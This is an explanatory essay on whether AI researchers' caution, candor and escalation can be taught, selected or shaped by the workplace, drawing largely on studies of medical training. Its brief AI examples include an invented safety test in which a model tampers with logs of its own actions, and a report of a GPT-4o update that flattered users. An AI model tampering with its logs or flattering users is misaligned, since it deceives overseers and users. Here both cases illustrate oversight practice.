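# Can safety-conscious judgment be cultivated in AI researchers, and what evidence would show it

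## Caution, candor and escalation in AI research work

AI researchers make many small decisions about safety, such as whether to recheck a strange result, put a doubt in writing or let a release go ahead. Safety-conscious judgment means noticing that something may be unsafe, weighing it soundly, and acting on it. Other professions have long tried to cultivate similar judgment. Medicine has decades of research on its attempts, while few people have studied AI researchers directly, so most of the evidence on whether training works comes from doctors, nurses and their students.

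### An ambiguous result before a launch

In an invented case, a researcher reruns a safety test four days before her company releases a new AI model. The test gives the model a long computing task and checks whether it tampers with the log of its own actions. The previous version never did so in 200 runs. The new one does so in 3 of 200, which is still under the company's limit for a pass. A bug in the test software, which the researcher altered last week, may have caused two of the three.

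These results don't show whether the new model is worse than the old one. The usual 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 0.3% to 4.3% for 3 in 200 and 0% to about 1.8% for 0 in 200, so the ranges overlap.

The researcher has to do four things, and she could do any of them well and still fail at the next. She has to notice the problem, which means opening the records of the three runs instead of accepting the pass. She has to judge how likely the bug is, how bad the tampering would be if it were real, and whether she could find out with two days of checking. She has to report the problem, including her own software change. And if her manager answers that it is noise and can wait for the next version, she has to decide whether to take it to the person who signs off the release.

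Healthcare students often notice risks to patients without speaking up. In *Speaking Up About Patient Safety, Withholding Voice and Safety Climate*, a survey of Ibero-American healthcare students, 88.3% of the more experienced group had worried about a patient's safety at least once in the previous four weeks. About four in ten said they had seen a risky situation and stayed silent. These figures are self-reported, and people have reasons to underreport staying silent.

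In late 2026, AI agents write much of the code at the leading AI companies. People exercise judgment mostly when they review the agents' output, interpret test results, halt a training run that looks wrong, or approve a release.

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT service, shows that decision-makers can misjudge a warning even after others have noticed something wrong and reported it. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the automated evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, but some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. None of them explicitly named flattery as the problem, and the company had no release test for it. Managers gave the evaluations and user feedback more weight than the testers'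 concerns, launched the update, and began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI has since described the launch as "the wrong call" and promised to let such hard-to-quantify warnings block a release.

### Three habits, and what lies behind them

**Caution** means holding back or checking further when the evidence of safety is weak, without treating everything as dangerous. If a researcher objects to every launch, her objections don't help colleagues tell the unsafe ones from the rest. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes that the more severe and irreversible a possible failure is, the stronger the evidence a claim of safety needs. Under that rule, 3 odd runs in 200 could be trivial in a spelling tool but a reason to stop in a system that controls its own logs.

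**Candor** means reporting unwelcome results, doubts and one's own errors fully, without waiting to be asked. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, requires them to be open with patients when something goes wrong. Its written guidance, *Openness and honesty when things go wrong*, extends the duty to the doctor's own organisation and to near misses, where nobody came to harm. AI research has no binding equivalent. Navaie's proposed code would have researchers report null and negative results as well as successes. His pilot check of ten papers on AI alignment (the problem of keeping a system's aims compatible with human values) gives a rough idea of current habits. Nine of the ten discussed their limitations or remaining risks in some substance, but none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attempt to break its central claim. Navaie did all the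 coding himself, and ten papers is very few, but the contrast is believable because inviting a stranger to test a result is much harder than admitting its limits in a paragraph.

**Escalation** means taking a concern to someone with the power to act on it when the first response is inadequate. In medicine, the GMC's one-page guide *Raising concerns* tells doctors to put the matter right themselves if they can, then raise it with their team or a neighbouring department, then go higher in the organisation, and then seek help from an advocate for people who speak up, or independent advice. They should keep a written record throughout. The Medical Protection Society (MPS), which advises doctors on such disputes, says the regulator becomes involved when local procedures have failed or the local contact is part of the problem. The invented researcher could take the earlier steps, but she has no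 professional regulator to go to.

Caution, candor and escalation are all behaviors, and each can have several different causes. *The ASK-SEAT*, a rating scale for medical students, divides competence into attitude, skills and knowledge, as medical educators often do. In the invented case, *knowledge* is understanding that 3 in 200 and 0 in 200 may not really differ. *Attitude* is believing the question is worth a delay. *Skill* is being able to design the two-day check, or to word the concern so that a busy manager reads it to the end. A researcher may have all of these and still say nothing, so we need a separate term, *conduct*, for what she does that week.

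*Disposition* is harder to establish. It means a lasting tendency to act in a certain way across different situations, so one good act is poor evidence of it. She may have spoken up because her company's release form has a box for doubts and someone checks the box. Someone would have to watch her in several settings to find out whether she would also speak up at another company, under a hostile manager, or about a model she had built herself, and hardly anyone does this. Medical educators have faced the same difficulty. *Emergency residents' self-perceived readiness for practice* reports that Cruess and colleagues added a level called "Is", for professional identity, above "Does", which had been the top level of a well-known assessment scheme.

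### Four rungs of evidence

That scheme is Miller's pyramid, named for George Miller, an American medical educator who argued in 1990 that medical schools tested too much of what students knew and too little of how they would behave with a patient. *Revisiting Miller's pyramid in medical education* (Witheridge, Ferns and Scott-Smith, 2019) describes its four levels, which rise from knowledge through applied knowledge and performance in a simulation to performance in a real clinic. People who evaluate training courses tend to use Kirkpatrick's model instead, which *Harnessing power of simulation training effectiveness with Kirkpatrick model* dates to 1959. Its levels are reaction (whether trainees liked the course), learning, behavior on the job, and results for the organisation.

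Put together, the two give four rungs of evidence about a person's judgment, from weakest to strongest.

| Rung | What it would look like for an AI researcher | Miller | Kirkpatrick |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people say of themselves | "I would raise a concern like that" | no level | reaction |
| What they answer on a test | Picks the best response to a written dilemma | knows, knows how | learning |
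| What they do in a simulation | Finds and raises a problem hidden in an exercise | shows how | learning |
| What they do at work | Raises a real doubt about a real launch | does | behavior |

Kirkpatrick's results, such as fewer harmful releases, lie beyond all four, since many things besides one person's judgment affect them.

People's reports of their own behavior can differ widely from what they do. Hand disinfection in hospitals shows this unusually clearly because observers can count it. Lamping, Tomsic and colleagues (2022), in *Do task and item difficulty affect overestimation of one's hand hygiene compliance?*, surveyed physicians and nurses in the surgical clinics of six German hospitals and compared their estimates with direct observation in the same hospitals. Physicians estimated that they disinfected their hands before 93.4% of aseptic tasks, such as changing a dressing, but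 observers recorded a rate of 31.7%. The researchers did not match individuals' estimates to their observed behavior, and only 28.4% of the physicians returned the questionnaire, so part of the gap could come from who answered. But the observers worked openly, and being watched seldom makes people clean their hands less, so the observers' presence is unlikely to explain the low rate.

Participants overestimated their compliance most for the tasks where observed compliance was lowest. Nurses complied much more often than physicians before aseptic tasks (55.5% against 31.7%), yet the two groups gave almost identical estimates of their own compliance. A questionnaire could likewise miss a difference in conduct between people who had taken a training course and people who had not.

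Simulation removes much of that problem, but an examiner sees what the student does and has to guess at the reasoning. Witheridge and colleagues point to a study of 65 fourth-year medical students in which scores on a standard simulated examination did not correlate with diagnostic reasoning. Caution is hard to assess for the same reason, since two researchers may both ask for a delay, one after weighing the evidence and the other out of habit. Participants also know that they are in an exercise, which may affect how they behave.

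Evidence from real work is scarce even in medicine. *Exploring the activities and outcomes of digital teaching and learning*, a review of practical-skills teaching for the health and social care professions, found 42 studies that measured performance in a simulated or teaching setting and none that measured it in independent practice. Some studies labeled as measuring behavior also rely on self-report. Gallant, Oddone Paolucci and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of the Kirkpatrick Model in Post-secondary Health Sciences Education*, reviewed 34 evaluations of training programs, of which 88% measured reactions, 85% learning, 65% behavior and 41% results. Nine of the 22 "behavior" studies used surveys in which trainees described themselves, so those nine belong on the lowest rung despite their label.

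### Why medicine, and where the comparison fails

Medicine resembles AI research in some important ways, and no other profession is an obviously better source of evidence. In both fields, highly trained people work in hierarchies, under time pressure, on things that can hurt others, and juniors often see a problem before seniors do. Researchers have also long studied how medical training affects people, including through the hidden curriculum, which is what trainees learn from the conduct and rewards around them.

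Still, medicine and AI development differ greatly. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) lists four things that medicine has and AI development lacks: a common aim with duties owed to a client, a professional history with settled norms, tested methods for turning principles into practice, and real accountability. Some of these directly affect whether findings about doctors apply to AI researchers.

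State medical boards in the United States can take away a doctor's licence. The *FSMB Census of Licensed Physicians in the United States, 2024* (2025) counted 1,082,187 doctors with active licences, and the Texas Medical Board (2025) disciplined 13 physicians at a single meeting that December. Software development has no general licensing standard, as *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) points out. Mittelstadt observes that the main professional societies in computing can expel a member, but the expelled member can go on working. The EU has since passed its AI Act, which puts duties on the organisations that supply and use AI systems but does not license the people who build them.

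This makes every medical study harder to interpret. Medical students take a course on honesty under an unspoken threat of punishment, which may account for some of the course's apparent effect. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis, a study that pools earlier ones, which found that codes of ethics made no discernible difference to conduct unless organisations built them into their culture and enforced them. The same course might have less effect on AI researchers. Medical boards also keep records, which let researchers check years later whether early warning signs predicted misconduct. Nobody keeps such records for AI researchers.

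A doctor's mistake usually affects a patient in the room, often soon. People who design and train AI systems may never learn the effects of their decisions, and on large teams there may be no single person who made them. Mittelstadt adds that distance from potential victims makes unethical professional behavior more likely. Doctors also spend years under supervision before they practise alone, while an AI researcher may arrive from a doctorate, an engineering job or an AI safety fellowship of a few months.

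Medical findings should therefore apply best to AI research when they concern things the two fields share, such as a junior's reluctance to contradict the person who writes her reference, and worst when they depend on doctors having a licence or a patient. This prediction is based on the mechanisms involved, and nobody has tested it.

### Researchers disagree about what is dangerous

AI researchers have less common ground than doctors about which dangers deserve attention. Doctors argue over treatments, but they broadly agree that a patient's death is a bad outcome and an infected wound is a warning. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), the largest survey on this question, analysed 4,260 responses from people who had recently written AI papers. The University College London team collected the responses in June and July 2024 and published the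 results in March 2026.

Of those researchers, 87% thought AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. The survey also included an open question about the one thing that most worried respondents about AI. Only about 3% named existential risk, meaning catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI, and another 4.0% named alignment and control. Malicious use was the most common answer at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs.

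That 3% doesn't measure how many researchers think extinction is possible, because the question asked for a single top worry. A researcher who answered "malicious use" may also think extinction quite possible. The response rate was 7.6%, counting everyone who opened and started the survey; the responses analysed come to about 4.3% of the 99,516 people invited. O'Donovan and colleagues expect some self-selection. Because 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, the survey is weak evidence about the people who approve releases at the largest AI companies. The answers are also more than two years old. The survey does establish that respondents' top worries varied widely, with none attracting much more than a tenth of the answers.

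This disagreement has fairly little effect on candor and escalation. A researcher who worries about biased hiring software and one who worries about extinction can both report a bad result in full and take it over a manager's head. Caution is harder to assess, because how much evidence is enough depends on how bad one thinks the harm could be. An assessment built around extinction would partly measure whether the researcher already accepts that risk, and a course could raise scores by changing researchers' opinions without improving their judgment. A better exercise would hide an uncontroversial fault, such as test questions that had leaked into the training data, because people who otherwise disagree about AI safety will agree that the resulting score is wrong.

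## Three views: taught, selected, or produced by the workplace

Suppose two researchers take an exercise like that, and only one reports the leaked test questions. Perhaps a mentor taught her to look for such faults and report them. Perhaps she was already inclined to do so when she applied for the job. Or perhaps her colleagues thank people who find a bad result, and the other researcher's colleagues don't.

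Each view suggests a different priority. If teaching works, AI companies and funders should pay for courses and mentors. If people's characters change little once they start work, choosing the right people matters more. If the workplace shapes judgment most, companies should change who can stop a release and how they treat people who ask for one to be stopped.

### Taught: judgment grows through practice

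In *The Nicomachean Ethics* (about 350 BCE), Aristotle argued that nobody is good by nature. A stone keeps falling however often someone throws it upwards, but people change with repetition, and "we become just by doing just acts". He compared this to learning the lyre, where practice produces bad players as well as good ones, so beginners need a teacher. By the same reasoning, a researcher who spends her first year accepting odd results without investigating them is learning poor judgment.

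Aristotle argued that people can do just acts before they are just, because they can act at someone else's suggestion, much as a pupil can write a correct sentence because the teacher told him what to write. In his view, an act shows virtue only when the person knows what she is doing, chooses the act for its own sake and acts from a settled character. A researcher who records her doubts only because someone checks the form is still like the pupil. On Aristotle's account, the form is worth having even so, because repeatedly recording doubts may turn her into someone who does it unprompted.

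Aristotle wrote that people who study ethics without practising it are like patients who listen carefully to their doctor but follow none of the doctor's orders. By this standard, a lecture course on AI safety would not count as moral training. He also thought that a virtue lies between two failings, as courage does between cowardice and rashness, and that people have to work out for themselves what each occasion calls for. Caution fits this pattern, since a researcher can fail by objecting to every launch or to none.

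Medical writers call the ability to work this out practical wisdom, or *phronesis*, Aristotle's word. *A Critical Interpretive Literature Review of Phronesis in Medicine* (Jameel, 2025) reviews 73 papers on it. The most common recommendations are apprenticeship under a supportive supervisor, role models who have practical wisdom, and regular reflection on real cases. One format for this reflection is the Balint group, in which clinicians discuss their dealings with patients to understand the relationship and what distresses them about it. They don't have to agree on a treatment. AI researchers could do something similar with launches that made them uneasy.

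Most of the papers Jameel found are theoretical, and their authors disagree about whether practical wisdom can be taught. Earlier writers tended to think it can. Many later ones think educators can only provide the conditions in which it develops. The teaching view can partly accommodate this, because a supervisor who arranges the right experiences is still teaching. But the more practical wisdom depends on conditions, the closer the teaching view comes to the workplace view.

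Stories may supply some of the experience that beginners lack. *The fundamental role of storytelling and practical wisdom*, an article on the ethics education of junior doctors, builds on the idea that people acquire practical wisdom from exemplars, but concedes that researchers know very little about how doctors acquire it. *Using practical wisdom to facilitate ethical decision-making* describes videos and a debating resource that draw on the experience of doctors at all career stages, and argues that trainees needn't wait until they are older to start learning from the wider profession. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o launch could serve the same purpose for AI researchers, because it shows how vague a correct warning sounded before anyone knew it was correct.

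Many medical educators now want to instill more than good behavior, and they call their aim professional identity formation. *Professional Identity Formation in the model curriculum of human medicine in Oldenburg* defines this as a long process in which future doctors align their personal identity with their professional role. Someone who thinks of herself as a doctor, and believes that doctors admit their errors, has less to decide about whether to admit her own. Richard and Sylvia Cruess of McGill University did much to spread this idea, and in 2015 they and three colleagues published a widely used model of it.

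In *Being, becoming, and belonging* (2024), Sternszus, Steinert and colleagues, including Richard Cruess, revised that model. The 2015 version assumed that role models would be plentiful and mostly beneficial. The revision acknowledges extensive evidence that they can do harm. It also recognizes that students examine the profession's norms and sometimes reject them, or hide parts of themselves to get by. A student who is hiding her disagreement might look professional to every examiner and stop behaving that way once she qualifies.

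AI researchers have no single professional identity to grow into. The same person may think of herself as a scientist, an engineer or an early employee of a fast-growing company, and each role comes with its own idea of what to do about an odd result. Navaie's proposed code for alignment research would give the field one shared norm, *organised scepticism*, the sociologist Robert Merton's term for scientists' practice of routinely doubting one another's claims. Navaie thinks AI researchers do this too politely. He wants an independent group to review every major safety claim, assume the result is wrong and try to disprove it. He also wants people who find flaws to get career credit.

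A newcomer to such a field would see senior researchers' results routinely attacked and would probably find it easier to question a result herself. This is an inference, since Navaie wrote his code for research claims and offers no training programme. He scored eight influential papers from 0 to 2 on how systematically the researchers had tried to break their own systems. Two papers on red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its faults) averaged 1.5, and four on training models from human preferences averaged 0. Perhaps different branches of the field teach different habits, but Navaie picked the papers himself and did most of the scoring, and papers about attacking systems were bound to score well.

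### Selected: people arrive with their characters

New AI researchers are usually in their twenties or older. Personality psychologists have found that how adults rank against one another on traits such as conscientiousness, the tendency to be careful and dependable, changes slowly. Personnel psychologists, who study hiring, have found that conscientious people do somewhat better in many kinds of job. If caution and candor resemble these traits, a course of a few weeks comes very late. Even Aristotle lends this view some support, since he thought it made "all the difference" which habits people form from their youth.

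Many medical schools already select partly on character, using interviews or situational judgment tests to look for honesty and responsibility as well as academic ability. They do this because a school teaches all its students much the same things, and a dishonest student who gets in may practise for forty years. Jameel notes that Boudreau and colleagues, who work on professional identity, have considered whether schools should recruit students who already have a good moral foundation for practical wisdom. The revised identity model is compatible with this, because it starts from the values and experience that students bring.

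Some arithmetic shows how powerful selection could be. Suppose that applicants' scores on an admissions measure, and their later conduct, both follow a bell curve. Then

average gain in conduct = *r* × *i*

where *r* is the correlation between score and later conduct, and *i* is how far the average successful applicant scores above the average applicant. The gain and *i* are both in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread. An employer that takes the top 10% of applicants has an *i* of about 1.75. With a modest *r* of 0.3, its recruits' conduct will be about half a standard deviation better than that of recruits it had picked at random. A course would have to improve the average person by that much, and keep the improvement going, to do as well.

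The gain shrinks quickly when the employer is less selective or *r* is lower. An employer that takes half its applicants has an *i* of about 0.8, so it gains only a quarter of a standard deviation from the same measure. If *r* is 0.1, even an employer that takes one applicant in ten gains less than a fifth of a standard deviation. Nobody knows what *r* is for safety-conscious judgment in AI researchers, so the arithmetic supports selection only if someone can find a measure that works.

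If a careful company hires the most careful people, its competitors choose from those who are left, and the field as a whole may be no safer. Selection helps the whole field only when it changes who enters or who holds which job. Changing who holds which job may be the better opportunity, because a company that can't make its average researcher more careful could still put its most careful person in charge of approving releases.

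Selectors can also choose the wrong people. Applicants to an AI safety programme know roughly what the interviewers hope to hear, and an applicant who is good at pleasing interviewers may be poor at contradicting a manager. Sternszus and colleagues argue that culturally dominant groups have largely set the medical profession's norms, so a medical school that screens for "professional" character could easily favor people who resemble existing doctors.

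### Produced by the workplace: people do what the organisation allows

Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a few engineers repeatedly and correctly warned that launching in temperatures colder than the rockets were designed for would make failure more likely. Managers at NASA and its contractor were under pressure to launch, and they went ahead despite the warnings. Better training or hiring would not obviously have helped, since the engineers already had the judgment that training and hiring are supposed to supply.

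*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) uses Challenger and other disasters to argue that safety depends on the whole organisation. AUC, or "area under the curve", is a common measure of how well a model classifies things. The title adapts *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 book attacking American carmakers for blaming crashes on drivers. Kroll and colleagues think AI companies and researchers make a similar mistake when they look for safety in a model's test scores. They accept that individuals make bad decisions, but argue that these lead to accidents only where the system's structure allows it.

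The hazards they describe include constant rush, rewards for shipping products, and a culture of "no bad news". When a test by Silicon Valley Bank's risk department showed that rising interest rates would hurt the bank's bond holdings, the department changed the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, which set off the run that destroyed it. At Meta, the chief operating officer named her personal conference room "Only Good News". An employee who concludes from such signals that nobody wants to hear her doubts may be right about her workplace, whatever her character.

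These case studies are all of disasters. Plenty of organisations rush and reward growth without a catastrophe, so the cases can't show how much rushing raises the risk. They also don't rule out that more stubborn people would have stopped some of the failures. They do establish that sound warnings from competent people sometimes fail to prevent a disaster.

Kroll and colleagues warn AI companies against treating safety culture as a component to install, like an operating system. Their example is the official critic, someone a company appoints to argue against each launch. Experiments with devil's advocates have found limited effects when the dissent isn't genuine or colleagues regard it as a formality. The critic also needs access to information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision. Without these, the appointment may only make a launch look better examined than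 it was.

Their most useful positive example comes from the software industry. Engineers who keep large online services running often work with an *error budget*, an amount of failure the company has agreed to tolerate. A service that promises to be available 99.9% of the time may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once it has used up those minutes, the team delays new features. Managers can usually override the rule, but doing so is deliberately difficult, and they have to explain their decision afterwards.

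It is important that managers commit themselves before anyone knows which launch will be delayed. The invented researcher with 3 odd runs in 200 has to persuade a busy manager that her doubts justify a delay. If the company had decided in advance that any sign of log tampering meant two days of checking, she would only need to report the runs. That would take much less courage, for her or for a timid colleague. Kroll and colleagues don't expect this to work everywhere. Managers have their own reasons to keep a commitment about downtime, because downtime costs the company money. Where safety conflicts with the company's interests, they think the commitment has to come from outside, for example through regulation.

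The sociologist Frederic Hafferty made a similar argument about the hidden curriculum in medicine. He argued that reformers who rewrite what students hear in class overlook what students learn from the institution the rest of the time. For example, students who hear a lecture on candor also see what happens to a resident who admits a mistake, and that can undercut the lecture.

AI companies lack several things that helped other industries build safety cultures. AI researchers disagree about the dangers, and their mistakes rarely hurt them personally, as a pilot's can. Checklists and drills keep people careful between accidents, but they work best against dangers that people already understand. AI companies also took many of their habits from universities, where few researchers had to think about the harm their work might do, and from start-ups, which prized speed. A safety culture is still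 hard to replace, because audits and safety standards become formalities when the people carrying them out don't care about the result. Red-teaming and regular searches for future risks might partly fill the role that checklists play in other industries.

### Where the views overlap

Each of these views may be partly true, and some of the best arguments for one also support another. Aristotle thought that lawmakers make citizens good by forming habits in them, and that a good constitution differs from a bad one in how well it does this. On this view, a workplace is a kind of teacher. A researcher who spends five years at a company that halts launches over small anomalies may keep expecting this at her next job, because the habit she formed there has become her own.

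Teaching may work only where the organisation supports it. Kroll and colleagues accept that some team training substantially improves safety when it helps people get past hierarchy and rigid roles. But they add that a junior pilot's decision to overrule a senior one stands only if the organisation has already decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a catastrophe. Similarly, Jameel reports that some medical writers doubt that practical wisdom can develop at all in a constraining system.

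Navaie's proposal faces the same difficulty at the level of companies. A company that invites hostile checks of its safety claims spends time and money that its competitors don't. He therefore doesn't expect his code to spread by persuasion alone, and his plan for teaching a norm relies mostly on changing incentives. Under that plan, conferences and journals could refuse safety papers that lack independent checks, regulators could write the requirements into their codes of practice, and funders could set aside 5–10% of their safety-research budgets for attempts to refute prominent claims.

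Selection and the workplace also affect each other. Kroll and colleagues observe that leading AI experts can choose among employers, and do move according to how serious a company seems about safety. A company with a good reputation for safety will attract careful people, who then make it more careful, while one that ignores warnings will tend to lose the people who give them. After a few years the two companies' staff may behave very differently, and an outsider couldn't easily tell how much of the difference came from the rules rather than from who had stayed.

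### What each view predicts

Because of this overlap, comparing graduates of a safety programme with other researchers would do little to show which view is right. The graduates may behave better because of the programme, because it admitted careful people, or because they now work at careful companies. Four more precise comparisons could help. Each prediction assumes that one view is the full explanation.

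| Comparison | Taught | Selected | Produced by the workplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and untrained people who were alike at the start | Trained people act better | No difference | Little difference between people at the same employer |
| Accepted and narrowly rejected applicants to a programme | Accepted applicants act better | Almost no difference | No difference, unless acceptance leads to a different kind of employer |
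| The same person before and after changing employer | Conduct stays much the same | Conduct stays much the same | Conduct moves toward what the new employer rewards |
| Follow-up after two years | The gain from training lasts | No gain to lose; early differences between people persist | Any gain lasts only where the employer supports it |

In the comparison with narrowly rejected applicants, a programme with 30 places trains the applicant it ranked 29th but not the one it ranked 32nd, though the two are probably very similar. If they later behave differently, their characters at the time of application are unlikely to be the reason. Their employers could be the reason, since a place on the programme may help people get certain jobs, so anyone running this comparison would have to record where people went to work.

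Changes of employer are informative only if people don't choose the new employer for its attitude to safety. A researcher who leaves because her manager ignored a warning will probably look for a better manager, and she may have been growing bolder before she left. Changes that people didn't choose are better evidence, such as when one company buys another and the staff may keep their projects but get new managers and new release rules.

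No single comparison separates all three views. If researchers behaved the same way after changing employers, that would count against the workplace view but fit the other two. If applicants narrowly rejected from a training programme later behaved no differently from those it accepted, that would count against the teaching view, or at least against that programme, but would be consistent with the selection and workplace views. The selection view also needs direct evidence that a measure taken before people are hired predicts what they do years later, in more than one workplace.

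The disagreement depends on a few questions of fact, and medicine has evidence on all of them. One is whether professional training erodes ideals. If students become less honest or less caring as they train, the teaching view is harder to defend, though its supporters could reply, following Aristotle, that bad practice makes people worse. Another is whether deliberate teaching changes what people do, as well as what they know and say. If it doesn't change what they do, the case for courses is weak, even if their content is sensible.

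A third question is whether the workplace overrides researchers' training and character. If careful people stop speaking up under a hostile manager, that would weaken both the training and selection views. The workplace view would be weakened by large, lasting differences between colleagues under the same manager. Testing any of these views depends on whether safety-conscious judgment can be measured at all. When a study finds no effect of training, the course may have been ineffective or the test may have been unable to detect a change, and the results alone would not be enough to tell which.

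## Whether professional training wears ideals down

Many doctors believe that medical training leaves students less caring and less principled, a decline researchers call *erosion of ideals*. If this decline happens, it would show that people's ideals can still change in their twenties, which weakens the case for relying on selection.

### How a hospital could teach the wrong lesson

The usual explanation for erosion is the hidden curriculum. In *The hidden curriculum, ethics teaching, and the structure of medical education*, Hafferty and Franks (1994) responded to calls for more ethics teaching in medical schools. They saw all of medical education as moral training, with the ethics class only a small part of it. They therefore disagreed with the many doctors who thought a school could teach students to recognize and reason about ethical problems but couldn't change their characters.

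A hypothetical medical student shows how training could wear ideals down. Her lecturers have taught her to tell patients that she is a student. On her first morning on the ward, the resident introduces her to a patient as "doctor", because patients ask fewer questions that way. The resident helps decide her grade, and the grading form has a line for teamwork but none for correcting a resident. At lunch, someone does an impression of a colleague who explains every risk until his patients panic, and she learns that people laugh at doctors like him. Later the patient finds out that she was a student and complains, but nothing happens to the resident. By then she has called herself "doctor" several times. Nobody has told her that misleading patients is acceptable, and she would still say in an ethics exam that it is wrong.

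*The Hidden Curriculum*, an article on how trainees absorb medicine's culture, points out that doctors can teach values unintentionally through a joke or a silence. Hafferty later suggested looking for a school's hidden curriculum in its policies, evaluations, spending and slang.

Other writers have used the term "hidden curriculum" much more loosely. Parra Larrotta, Hernández Rincón and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of the Hidden Curriculum in Medical Education*, complain that people often confuse it with the informal curriculum, the unplanned teaching in corridors and cafeterias. Of the 29 papers they reviewed, 27 reported some benefit of the hidden curriculum, such as a stronger professional identity, and 17 reported some harm, such as reinforcing hierarchy. They left out quantitative studies and didn't rate the quality of the rest, so we can't infer from these counts how often it helps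 or harms students. An idea that covers both the kind mentor and the cruel joke can also explain almost any result after the fact. To test it, researchers have to specify which joke, rule or grading form is supposed to have which effect.

An earlier review, *Humanism, the Hidden Curriculum, and Educational Reform* (2015), covered 200 texts and found that they focused heavily on harm, especially the moral erosion of doctors. Most of the proposed reforms targeted students and teaching staff, and very few targeted organisations. This is odd, because Hafferty's argument was about the institution. If the grading form is part of the problem, a class where students reflect on their values won't change it.

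### Students who acted against their own ethics

Clinical clerks, who are medical students working in hospitals, have described this kind of pressure themselves. For *Do clinical clerks suffer ethical erosion*, Feudtner, Christakis and Christakis (1994) sent an anonymous questionnaire to all 1,853 third- and fourth-year students at six medical schools in Pennsylvania. Of the 665 who replied, 58% said they had done something they believed was unethical, and 52% said they had misled a patient. 98% had heard doctors speak of patients in derogatory terms. 61% had seen other members of the medical team do something they considered unethical, and about half of those students felt like accomplices. 62% believed that at least some of their ethical principles had eroded or disappeared.

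The students' answers also fit the mechanism. Those who had witnessed unethical behavior were more likely to have acted improperly themselves, either for fear of a poor evaluation (an odds ratio of 1.37, where 1 would mean no difference) or to fit in with the team (1.45). Those who had done so for fear of a poor evaluation were also more likely to report that their principles had eroded (2.25). Because erosion was so common, that difference is smaller than it sounds. If half of the other students reported erosion, 69% of those who had acted out of fear would have reported it.

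Feudtner and colleagues surveyed the students only once, so they couldn't tell whether the students' principles had changed. A student who has become gloomy about medicine might also remember more bad behavior, both her colleagues' and her own, which would produce the same correlations even if the behavior hadn't caused any erosion. Nearly two-thirds of the students didn't reply, but the pressure was clearly not rare. Even if none of the nonrespondents had ever done anything unethical, the students who admitted to it would make up about a fifth of all the students at the six schools.

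Two-thirds of those who replied had felt bad or guilty about something they had done as clerks. This complicates the idea that their ideals had worn away, because a student who feels guilty still holds the standard she broke. Many of these students seem to have kept their principles and acted against them, mostly because of who was grading or watching them. That fits the workplace view better than a change of character does. If Aristotle was right about habit, though, the guilt may not last, since a student who misleads patients often enough may stop noticing it.

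### The fall in empathy scores

Most later research on erosion has measured empathy. Empathy here mainly means understanding a patient's experience and concerns, being able to convey that understanding, and intending to help. The most common measure is the Jefferson Scale, a questionnaire in which students rate their agreement with each of 20 statements from 1 to 7, so totals range from 20 to 140.

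The best-known study, *The devil is in the third year* (Hojat, Vergare and colleagues, 2009), comes from Jefferson Medical College, where the scale was developed. The researchers gave the questionnaire to 456 students on their first day and again at the end of each year. Scores barely changed for two years, fell significantly in the third, when the curriculum shifts toward patient care, and stayed lower until graduation. The falls were similar for men and women, and for students heading for different specialties. Only 121 students identified themselves on all five questionnaires and could be followed individually throughout, but the others showed much the same pattern as a group.

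In *Empathy Decline and Its Reasons*, Neumann, Edelhäuser and colleagues (2011) found similar results when they reviewed 18 studies, 11 of medical students and 7 of residents. Nine of the 11 student studies reported a significant fall in empathy, including all three that followed the same students over time, and none of the 18 found a rise over training as a whole. The studies that looked at distress, such as burnout or depression, linked it to lower empathy. The review attributes this distress to causes including humiliation by senior doctors, long hours, too little sleep and the shock of encountering illness and death. Neumann and colleagues concede that the evidence isn't strong enough to establish what causes what.

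Hardly any of this research compares medical students with other young people. One exception, which Neumann and colleagues describe, is a survey of 531 students at five German and Swiss universities. It measured *moral judgment competence*, the capacity to make decisions based on one's own moral principles and act on them, which is closer to safety-conscious judgment than empathy is. Economics and psychology students scored considerably higher later in their studies, while medical students scored lower. This suggests that something about medicine, rather than getting older, was responsible for the medical students' lower scores. But the survey tested students only once, so its early and late students were different people.

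Researchers have also asked students why they change. The University of Leicester's *Uncovering the “hidden curriculum” that drains medical students’ empathy* describes a 2023 review of 16 qualitative studies with 771 students. Once they began working with patients, students met stressful workloads, poor role models and a narrow focus on the biology of disease, and they adapted by becoming cynical and emotionally distant. The university says that the hidden curriculum "is responsible" for the loss of empathy, but qualitative studies can show only how students explain a change in themselves, not how many students changed or whether their explanations are correct.

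### How large the fall is

Colliver, Conlee and colleagues (2010), in *Reports of the Decline of Empathy During Medical Education Are Greatly Exaggerated*, thought that researchers had made far too much of these results. They reexamined 11 studies published between 2000 and 2008 and found that the average answer per question had fallen by about 0.2 points, on scales with five, seven or nine points. The results ranged from a rise of 0.1 to a fall of 0.5. They argued that adding up the answers to 20 or 30 questions makes small changes look important.

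Colliver and colleagues also suspected that the fall might come from which students replied. Four of the studies gave response rates for each year, and these dropped by an average of about 26 percentage points between the first and last years of training. If the more empathic students stopped replying, the average would fall even though nobody had changed. If the burned-out students stopped, the true fall would be larger than the recorded one. Nobody could tell which had happened, so the team considered even a slight decline unproven.

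Their point about response rates is strong. Their point about size is weaker, because whether 0.2 is a small change depends on how much students differ from one another. *Does Medical Curriculum Impact on Empathy*, a study of 336 medical students, gives the spread of scores on the Jefferson Scale. The standard deviation was about 11.4 points, which makes it possible to convert the fall into a standardised effect, a change measured in standard deviations:

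0.2 points per question × 20 questions = 4 points

4 points ÷ 11.4 points = 0.35 standard deviations

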